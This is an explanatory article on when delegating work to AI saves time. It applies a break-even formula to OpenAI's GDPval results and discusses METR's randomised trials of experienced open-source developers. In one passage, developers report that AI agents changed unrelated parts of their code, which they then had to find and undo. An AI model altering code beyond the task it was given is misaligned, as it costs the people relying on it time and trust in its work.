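# When does specifying a task to an AI cost more than doing it?

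## What does it cost to hand a task to an AI, and when does it pay?

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it the whole task while remaining responsible for the result. The AI may finish in minutes, but the person still has to explain the task, sometimes wait, check the result, and repair or redo any work that falls short. Delegation saves time only when these steps take the person less time than doing the task alone. Researchers have been measuring both amounts of time, partly to learn how much AI raises productivity and partly because supervising AI systems takes the same kinds of effort.

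GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025 to test AI models, includes one in which an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram that lets the crew at each venue set up the stage before the band arrives. The request is about 500 words long and appears in full in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a test that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis runs on the same tasks. The band has five musicians. The two lead singers use in-ear monitors, so each of their microphones needs a split cable. The drummer also sings but wants a floor speaker instead, at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

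A technician who has toured with this band already knows all of that but has to write it down for the AI. The specification cost, S, is the time spent writing out the context and constraints and making any later corrections to the request. Even 500 words leave some doubt, because the request puts the drum kit "center down stage", which in stage language means nearest the audience, where one would expect the singers. A colleague would probably guess what the writer meant.

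The technician then waits while the AI works. This waiting time, M, matters only if the technician has no other work to do. When the diagram comes back, the technician checks whether it is good enough, for example that it shows five floor speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right and that the input list matches the microphones. The time this takes is the checking cost, R. A wrong label takes a minute to fix. If the layout is a muddle, it may be quicker to redraw it by hand, which takes the doing time, H, the time an expert needs for the task without AI. How often that happens depends on the success rate, w, the share of attempts whose result the expert can accept. If the technician overlooks a mistake, crews will repeat it at every stop on the tour.

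The work of handing over a task has changed with the tools. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, worked mainly as autocomplete. The code already on the screen served as the request, and the programmer could check a suggestion in seconds, but each suggestion also saved only seconds. Chat assistants, which spread after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, took a request in ordinary language and returned a page or so of text or code, which the user then had to transfer into their work. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without instructions at each one. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI invited users to hand over "a messy, multi-part task" instead of managing every step. An agent can take on hours of work, so it can save more time. But the person may see little until the end, so they have to anticipate more in the request and check more afterward.

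It is hard to tell from ordinary use how much time AI tools save, because people give AI the tasks they expect it to do well, and keen users may differ from everyone else. A randomised trial avoids this selection effect by letting chance decide which people or tasks get AI. The two groups then differ systematically only in their use of AI, so if their finishing times differ by more than chance would explain, AI is the cause. The research group METR ran such a trial with experienced programmers in early 2025. A trial measures the total effect of certain tools on certain people and tasks, but it does not by itself show how much time went into writing requests, checking results or failed attempts.

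### OpenAI's cost analysis

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives such an account. It covers 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to concierges and film editors, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The occupations were chosen because they pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by an expert. Every task was reviewed by at least three other people and revised along the way. The cost analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, five per occupation.

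To score a model, experts from the same occupation compared its work with the human expert's, without labels, and said which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues then asked what would happen if a professional tried the AI first and did the task by hand only when the AI failed. They calculated this from four quantities measured separately, without running the experiment itself. The time to do the task by hand, H, averaged 404 minutes, as reported by the experts who wrote the tasks and corrected by other experts. The checking time, R, averaged 109 minutes, based on software logs of how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. The waiting time, M, came from OpenAI's records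 of how long each model ran. For w, they used the share of comparisons that the model won.

If the expert tries the AI once, the expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

The expert always spends time waiting for the AI and checking its work, and must also do the whole task when the AI fails. For GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, the wait (M) was about 4.5 minutes and the AI's success rate (w) was 39.0%. Checking took 109 minutes and doing the task without AI took 404, so the expected time with AI was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues express this as a ratio, 404 divided by 360, or 1.12x, which means tasks would take about 11% less time with AI. A ratio below 1 means that delegating takes longer than doing the task without AI.

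| Model | Success rate (w) | Doing time ÷ AI's running time | One try, then do it by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The third column ignores the human's time. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, reported that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures left out human oversight, iteration and integration. For GPT-5, counting the human's time reduces the speedup from 90x to 1.12x. The naive ratio also ranks GPT-4o first among these four models because it is the quickest, though it is the only one that makes the expert slower overall.

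The costs in money follow much the same pattern as the costs in time. At median US wages, the average task cost $361 to do and $86 to check, while GPT-5 itself cost under a dollar. GPT-4o was about 5,000 times cheaper than the expert, but an expert who kept retrying it would have spent nearly twice what it cost to do the work directly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later made a similar argument that customers should look at the price per task rather than the price per token, the unit of text AI companies bill by, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026).

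### The break-even success rate

One try saves time when M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H. Subtract H from both sides and rearrange, and the condition becomes:

w > (M + R) / H

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. With GDPval's averages, it is 109 / 404, or 27%, rising to 28% when GPT-5's few minutes of running time are included. GPT-4o's success rate of 12.5% is well below break-even, while o4-mini's 29.1% is just above it, which is why o4-mini's ratio is close to 1, at 1.02x.

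What if the expert does not give up after one failure? Suppose the expert allows up to n tries, each with the same chance of success. The second try happens only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. Summing these gives an expected time of

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

and, after subtracting H, the difference between delegating and doing is

(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × ((M + R)/w − H)

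The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n tries succeeds, which is positive for any w above zero. The sign therefore depends on the second factor, which is negative exactly when w is above (M + R)/H. This threshold is the same for any number of tries because each try takes the expert M + R minutes and has a chance w of saving H. Repeated tries therefore add to whatever time a single try saves or loses on average. That explains the last column of figures above, which assumes unlimited tries. GPT-5 rises from 1.12x to 1.39x, while GPT-4o falls from 0.87x to 0.46x, which means the task takes more than twice as long as it would without the AI.

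The gain also depends on review time. Even if a model answered instantly and its work were always acceptable, an expert who checked each result would still spend R minutes per task, so the gain could not exceed H/R. On these averages, that limit is 404 / 109, or about 3.7x. A larger gain requires faster checking, less checking, or tasks that take much longer to do than to check.

The 27% threshold is best read as an order of magnitude for a day's office work, because both the task time and the checking time are uncertain. In their summary of task characteristics, Patwardhan and colleagues also report a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, rather than 404 minutes, and a median of 5 hours. If the longer mean is right and checking still takes 109 minutes, the threshold drops to about 19%. For a task of median length with the same checking time, it is 36%. The checking time is uncertain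 because graders had to read more than one product and learn the task from scratch, which would make them slower than a person who wrote the request. But they could also compare the work against an expert's finished version, which someone who delegates a task doesn't have.

### Adding the cost of the request

OpenAI's formula has no S. The requests already existed, and professionals had refined them over several rounds of review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real work "it often takes effort to figure out the full context of a task", and they found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the requests. They also left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (what an expert knows but has not written down), on proprietary software, or on talking to other people. Good requests probably take longest to write for those tasks.

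With S included, the break-even success rate for one try becomes (S + M + R) / H. Suppose the request takes an hour to write, a plausible assumption for work that takes an expert nearly seven hours. The threshold then rises from about 27% to about 42%. GPT-5's expected time rises from 360 minutes to 420, and its speedup falls from 1.12x to 0.96x, so the task takes slightly longer with GPT-5 than without it.

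The number of tries also starts to matter, at least if the expert can use the same request for all of them. If the expert spends the hour writing the request only once and can try without limit, the threshold falls to (M + R) / (H − S), or about 33%, and GPT-5's ratio rises back above break-even, to roughly 1.15x. If the expert has to spend another hour rewriting the request after every failure, the threshold stays above 42% however many times they try, and GPT-5's ratio falls to about 0.91x. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a failure is due to chance or to a faulty request.

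Reuse helps in the same way. If a request takes an hour to write but serves for ten similar tasks, that comes to six minutes per task, and the threshold for each is back near 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement describes an extreme case, in which its finance team built one workflow to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. This is the company's account of its own product, but it shows that delegation is easiest to justify when one request covers many similar tasks. The band's technician is in the opposite position, because a request full of facts about five particular people is hard to reuse.

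When S + M + R exceeds H, the break-even rate is above 100%, and handing over the task takes longer than doing it, however good the model is. If specification takes an hour and checking takes 109 minutes, an AI can't save time on any task that an expert can do in under two hours and 49 minutes. Short tasks usually need shorter requests and checks, though, so the real cutoff should be lower.

Waiting can also make delegation less worthwhile. GPT-5 needed minutes for a GDPval task, but agents that operate ordinary software can run for much longer. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, estimates about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, down from about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval's averages, an expert who did nothing else during those 40 minutes would need the AI to succeed about 37% of the time to break even, before counting any time spent specifying the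 task. An expert who did other work while waiting would lose only the time taken up by the interruption.

### Repairs, repeated failures and missed errors

The formula is biased heavily against AI in one respect, because it adds the full 404 minutes after every failure, as if the expert threw the AI's work away. Often a failed attempt is a usable draft. If finishing it by hand takes less than about 72% of the time needed to do the task from scratch, delegation saves time on these averages even if the AI never produces an acceptable result, because 109 minutes of checking plus the repair still come to less than 404. If specifying the task takes another hour, the repair has to take less than about 57%. Drafts don't always save that much time, since finding the fault in someone else's spreadsheet can take longer than building a new one. Still, the assumption that failed work is thrown away matters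 more than most of the others.

Patwardhan and colleagues give another reason their method penalises the models too heavily. A professional who sees what went wrong will adjust the request, so the second try should succeed more often than the first, and checking should get quicker as the task becomes familiar. They also don't count any time for checking the human's work, although in many offices a supervisor would review that too.

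The published ratios, however, overstate the benefit of retries, because the formula for repeated tries needs each task's success rate and they use the average. Suppose GPT-5's 39% came from two equal groups of tasks, one where it succeeds 78% of the time and one where it always fails. A single try would still give 1.12x. Based on the average success rate, a second try after each failure should raise the ratio to 1.21x, but it would actually lower it to about 1.02x, because most second tries would go to the tasks where it always fails. The real split is surely less extreme, but a first failure is some evidence that the task is a bad one for AI, so the 1.39x for unlimited tries is optimistic. Even the one-try figure is a little too high, since the models won less often on longer tasks, where a failure reduces the savings most.

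Mistakes that get past the expert's check are more worrying. The formula assumes that every bad result is caught and redone. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they do not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields can be far out of proportion to the task. When they asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's losing products, about 3% were rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That would be just under 2% of all attempts. As a rough illustration, suppose that the check misses one bad result in ten. GPT-5's one-try saving then disappears if each missed error takes about 19 hours on average to put right. A faulty stage plot is unlikely to take that long at any one venue, but a faulty tax filing or drug dose easily could.

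### Success rates since 2025

GPT-5's 39% is out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, from December 2025, reported 70.9% "wins or ties" against human experts for that model. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. The published cost ratios still describe the AI of mid-2025, because the version that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same cost table with the same four models.

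OpenAI's later launches did not include comparable figures. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published for that model's launch in July 2026, gives only Elo ratings from Artificial Analysis, which are chess-style scores based on comparing models' work with one another. GPT-6 Astra was released in September without any GDPval figure, which TechRepublic found odd because OpenAI had linked the model to the arrival of human-level AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the tasks itself and rated Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol; Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the current version of the ranking with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, with 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points, so the order of those three means little. The firm fixes the scale by setting one DeepSeek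 model at 1600, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These ratings show which model is better, but not what share of its results an expert would accept, and without that share it is impossible to work out whether delegating a task is worthwhile.

The rate of "wins or ties" is not quite that share either. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the rate at which graders preferred the model's product, which would exclude ties. But OpenAI later listed GPT-5 at 38.8% wins or ties, close to the 39.0% in the cost table, so the table probably counts ties too. The public leaderboard reports the two measures separately, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

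Graders compared GPT-5's work with a human expert's, but people who delegate a task mostly want to know whether the result is usable. Work that loses the comparison can still be usable. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losses "acceptable but subpar", and judged only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If that share held for all its losses, about 82% of GPT-5's work would have been usable, and its one-try ratio would have been nearer 2.2x than 1.12x. But work that wins can also be unusable, if the human version was even worse. Graders may also have rewarded appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) pointed out that neat formatting can score points even when the content is no better, which doesn't help someone responsible for the figures in a spreadsheet.

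With those doubts in mind, we can put GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the formula and leave H and R unchanged. Ignoring waiting time, the expected total is about 170 minutes, a 2.4x speedup. Adding an hour of specification reduces the speedup to 1.8x. Both are far better than anything in the 2025 table, and 84.9% is well above the 42% threshold. But checking now takes 109 of those 170 minutes. A perfect model would save the other 61 minutes, while better work would reduce checking time only if it gave people a reason to check less.

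## Did AI tools slow experienced programmers down in early 2025?

The GDPval ratios are calculations, whereas METR ran a trial that timed people doing real work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Most of the work dates from February and March 2025, so the figure describes tools that programmers have since replaced. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer agents, the results pointed toward a speedup, although METR considers them unreliable. The first trial is still useful for understanding what caused the slowdown, because METR recorded what the programmers expected, what they believed afterward and how they spent their time.

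### The experiment

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the participants had worked on them for five years. METR paid the participants $150 an hour.

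Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split larger jobs into pieces of about two hours or less. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The tasks were listed before anyone knew the result, which matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A programmer with AI might write longer code that does the same thing, or divide one change into three, and appear more productive.

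One task was to fix a function in stdlib, a collection of JavaScript tools, that splits text into sentences. It treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

On the 136 tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 tasks, they had to work without generative AI, including AI autocomplete. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the change. Because these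 projects have strict standards for accepting code, a quick but sloppy solution would have saved them little time.

### Why the estimate is 19% and the raw gap 34%

The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than the tasks without it. But the coin flips had happened to give the AI group somewhat harder work. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. Chance easily produces a difference of that size, but it makes AI look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression:

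log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times followed the forecasts, and ε covers everything else. β measures the difference AI made between tasks with the same forecast. Adding β to log T multiplies the time by e^β, so the percentage change is e^β − 1. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

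The forecasts are a fair way to adjust for difficulty because the developers made them before the coin flip. As a rough adjustment, dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, so the harder tasks account for most of the gap between 34% and 19%. Using logarithms probably accounts for much of the rest, since it limits the influence of a few very long tasks.

The 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time runs from 2% to 39%, so the data fit anything from a trivial slowdown to a large one. That range may be slightly too narrow for conclusions about experienced developers in general, because it became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues allowed for the possibility that different developers might have given different results. Since the lower end is only 2%, a slightly wider interval could include zero, which would mean no slowdown.

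Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they changed how they measured time. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, so they had to estimate the time for later corrections. When they made the extreme assumption that every such task in one group needed another hour and those in the other group needed none, the slowdown was still 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the extra hour. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by video length and 24% by the developers' own reports.

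### What people expected

Before the results were known, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict them, and offered money for accurate answers. The developers made forecasts for each task and gave an overall estimate at the end. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages work out as follows:

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 61 |
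| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both groups. They were wrong about whether AI saved time overall, but they had some sense of where it would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, a third or more, and the slowdown was worse on tasks where they expected it to save less.

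The developers could easily have finished the study still believing in a speedup. Each did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, all of them different, so they never saw how long the same task took both ways. A 19% difference is hard to notice when one task takes 20 minutes and the next takes four hours. That explains why their estimates were inaccurate, but not why they leaned toward AI. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, considered this mistaken belief the most important finding, because so many claims about AI and productivity rest on surveys and anecdotes.

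### Where the time went

METR had people label what the developers were doing in screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. It discarded recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or times that did not match the developer's report, which left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reading and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle somewhat more often.

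These percentages are shares of the longer total. For the task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, waiting takes about 5 minutes, and reviewing and cleaning up take about 11. Those 16 minutes don't explain the whole slowdown, because the developers also saved time on coding and searching. The extra activities must have taken 19 minutes plus however much time was saved. If the saving was 10 minutes, the extra activities took 29, so prompting, idling and other activities must have added about 13.

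Specification and checking also explain only part of the slowdown. Newman adjusted each activity's share of time for the longer total and found that developers spent about as long as before on testing, debugging and managing their files, and considerably more time idle. Prompting and reviewing took more time than they saved on coding, and waiting and idling added to the loss. Newman suggests that developers lost their concentration while the AI worked. One told METR about using Twitter while waiting, while another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

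These activities are also hard to separate. Running the AI's code to see whether it worked counted as testing, so the 9% understates the time spent checking. A developer whose screen was still might have been reading the news, or might have been working out what to ask for next, which is part of specifying the task.

A larger problem is that METR labelled the shorter recordings first, because labelling is slow, and developers often didn't record small corrections after review. Newman learned from the researchers that the breakdown leaves out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. These may well include tasks where a developer prompted, checked and started again several times. The breakdown therefore describes the milder cases better than those that contributed most to the 19% slowdown.

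### The five likely causes

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five by comparing subsets of the tasks, watching the recordings and interviewing the developers. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so the evidence for each is only suggestive.

The first question was why AI slowed the developers down at all, since they could always choose not to use it. In principle, the worst result should have been no change. The most natural explanation is over-optimism, because people who believe a tool saves them a fifth of their time will keep using it even on tasks where it slows them down.

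Familiarity with the code is another likely cause. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers said they had experience with and on tasks they could do mostly from memory, though METR collected these ratings only in the second half of the study. One developer said that, in code they had specialised in, they saw "no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to a project), thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

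In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Becker (2025) said that an expert may already know the solution, so the remaining work is mostly typing, and explaining the task to an AI is an extra job. In the break-even formula, expertise reduces the doing time, H, much more than it reduces the time spent on the request or the check. The developer who fixed the "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" bug in 24 minutes would have saved time with AI only if writing the request, waiting and checking the result had taken less than 24 minutes in total.

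The size and age of the projects probably made the AI's work worse. Developers reported that it changed unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. One said it introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large reorganisation of the code.

That contributed to the fourth likely cause, low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. If we treat that as the success rate, a request saves time on average only when prompting, waiting and checking together take less than 44% of the time needed to write the same code by hand. Even this overestimates the time saved, because accepted suggestions usually needed more work. Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 56% often made major changes. Three quarters read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and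 did it by hand.

Much of the rejected or rewritten code worked, at least in a narrow sense. METR (2025) later gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that their code often did what it was supposed to, but nobody could easily use it as it was because it lacked tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. Nate Rush, who led the earlier trial with Joel Becker, told Fortune that developers spent "a lot of time cleaning up the resulting code" even when it was generally useful.

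The fifth cause is the developers' tacit knowledge of their projects. One participant said they knew what data the program would have to handle, and therefore that a particular line had to stay so that older uses of the program would keep working. The AI had no way to know this, and the developer found it "very hard" to supply as context. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who keeps making changes in the wrong place. Developers must either spend more time explaining what they know or accept a higher chance that the AI will fail.

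The trial can't show how much of the 19% slowdown comes from each of these causes, because old projects with strict standards also tend to have experienced maintainers and a lot of unwritten knowledge. The causes suggest that the same developers might have gained from AI on small new projects or unfamiliar code, which Becker and colleagues say is consistent with their results.

### Would better use of AI have changed the result?

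The most common objection was that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Most had spent tens to hundreds of hours with AI chat systems, but 56% had never used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect and that the developers were slower because they were still learning, though he also thought their deep knowledge of the code mattered. Rush replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools, and that outside reviewers had considered prompting the skill that mattered. Over 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience with prompting.

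The data give this objection only weak support. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and the result barely changed when Becker and colleagues left out each person's first eight tasks with AI. The best evidence for a learning curve was the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience before the study began. That developer was slower with AI, and the estimated effect for the two together is roughly zero. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test. But long experience would also make the comparison harder to interpret, since people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it.

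Other critics suspected that the experiment itself changed how people worked. Some participants said the study led them to overuse AI. According to Newman, developers who described their use as normal accounted for 70 of the 246 tasks, and AI slowed them down less than the others but still didn't speed them up. Developers might also have tried harder on tasks without AI, to outdo it. Newman says this effort should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the researchers saw no such change. Hourly pay may have weakened the incentive to finish quickly, but that applied to tasks with and without AI, and Becker saw no convincing sign of it in the recordings.

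The small sample is a more serious limitation, and because of it Becker advises readers to change their minds only modestly. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the average slowdown was not caused by one or two extreme cases. But 16 volunteers from unusually demanding projects are a poor guide to programmers in general. Developers who disliked the idea of giving up AI on half of their tasks could also have declined to take part. Becker and colleagues heard no such concern during recruitment, though one developer said afterward that giving up AI would discourage them from taking part again.

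The choice of tasks could have favored AI or worked against it. Participants described the tasks as normal work but on the small side, and the trial excluded design discussions and reviewing other people's code. Small, clearly defined tasks should suit AI, which would make the slowdown more surprising, but they are also the tasks that an expert can finish fastest alone.

Some of the extra time may have gone into more thorough work, since developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI, relative to the forecast length of the task. However, a gap that large could easily be chance, because a single automatically generated file can add thousands of lines. The researchers told Newman that they had noticed only slightly more tests and comments when they read the changes. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, though one would expect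 them to be slowed down more if the extra work explained the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The models were among the best available at the time. Developers who used much the same editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Developers used AI in about 84% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed, and in only 3 of 54 where it was not. They also did not abandon many tasks because of the random assignment, failing to finish seven without AI and six with it.

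Developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Quentin Anthony, another participant, suggested in a thread quoted by the newsletter article *Is AI Slowing Us Down?* that people overuse AI because they find it easy to optimise for "perceived enjoyment rather than time-to-solution". Anthony used AI for jobs it handled reliably, such as writing tests and understanding unfamiliar code, and avoided it for low-level code that has to run fast. The Decoder reported that Anthony also recommended setting a firm limit on the time spent with the AI.

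## What happened when the trial was repeated with newer agents?

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source programmers. Developers again listed their own tasks, and METR again randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

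Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February and explained in the same post why they considered them unreliable. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates from the two trials work out as follows:

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
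| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 |

METR reports "a speedup of -18%" for returning developers, meaning that tasks took 18% less time. The minus sign is easy to misread because a negative speedup would literally be a slowdown, but any second-hand account that reports this result as a slowdown is wrong.

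Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that made the opposite mistake and presented the 18% as an established productivity boost. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance, and the larger result comes from ten people. The change from 19% more time to 18% less could also have causes other than better tools, because six of the original 16 developers did not return, the pay was lower and the tasks were different.

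### How missing tasks hide a speedup

METR's main worry is that the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the trial. The problem began with recruitment, when more developers than before turned METR down because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant in the first trial was "torn" between helping with the research and wanting to use AI. The pay cut probably put some people off too, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI.

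Developers who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes each and the other two take 20 minutes each. All ten would take 1,000 minutes by hand and 800 with AI, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two best tasks out of the trial and does them with AI anyway, the remaining eight take 800 minutes by hand and 760 with AI, so the trial shows a saving of 5%. That figure is correct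 for those eight tasks, but it leaves out 160 of the 200 minutes that AI saves the developer. Leaving out the developers who are keenest on AI lowers the average saving across developers in the same way.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This skews the results most when the abandoned tasks were going badly. If a developer expects a job to take two hours by hand and gives up after four, those four hours are left out of the average, and working without AI looks faster than it was.

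The recorded times are also doubtful. Developers often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Counting all the time until the agent finished would make AI look too slow, but counting only the time spent typing requests and reading results might leave out time lost switching between tasks.

METR considers two other problems less severe. Some developers took on different work when they had agents, choosing tasks that suited AI. Some also said the quality of their work differed, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce equally good work.

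METR believes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It is plausible that the estimates understate the speedup, since developers in the first trial had some sense of where AI would help. The size of this bias is much harder to judge, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected large savings, and expectations in the first trial had been far too high. Any loss of practice at working by hand would make the estimates overstate the speedup.

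Fifty-seven developers agreed to do part of their work without AI, so Bowley goes too far in concluding that developers "won't work without it". METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing from the trial, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are likely to include the most active users of AI.

### What the remaining data can show

METR released its data, and an independent reanalysis estimated an overall time saving of 6%. On tasks where the developer had predicted AI would save at least an hour, the estimated saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

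The same analyst then roughly adjusted for the missing work. The adjustment assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, that the missing tasks benefit about seven percentage points more than the others, and that the missing developers benefit at least as much as the developer who benefited most in the trial. Averaging these groups gives a saving of about 20%.

These figures have no margins of error. The analyst tried other ways of dividing the tasks and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The cutoff also favors long tasks, since AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes, so the 12% may reflect task length as much as the developers' judgement. The highest of the 57 individual estimates is probably due in part to luck. The analyst chose values that lean toward large speedups and does not present the 20% as a best guess.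 But 20% isn't an upper limit either, because a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two saves 90%, and we can't tell from the trial data how many such tasks developers kept back.

### What workers reported in 2026

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about what AI did for them, and published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months.

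The survey asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, while value is how much more useful a person's work has become. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI made no difference to the other nine tenths, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it may not be worth much.

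The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. METR also asked three questions about value, including how many months it would take to produce an equally valuable month's work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent an employer would need to hire if none of them had AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked the same question about different dates, the median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

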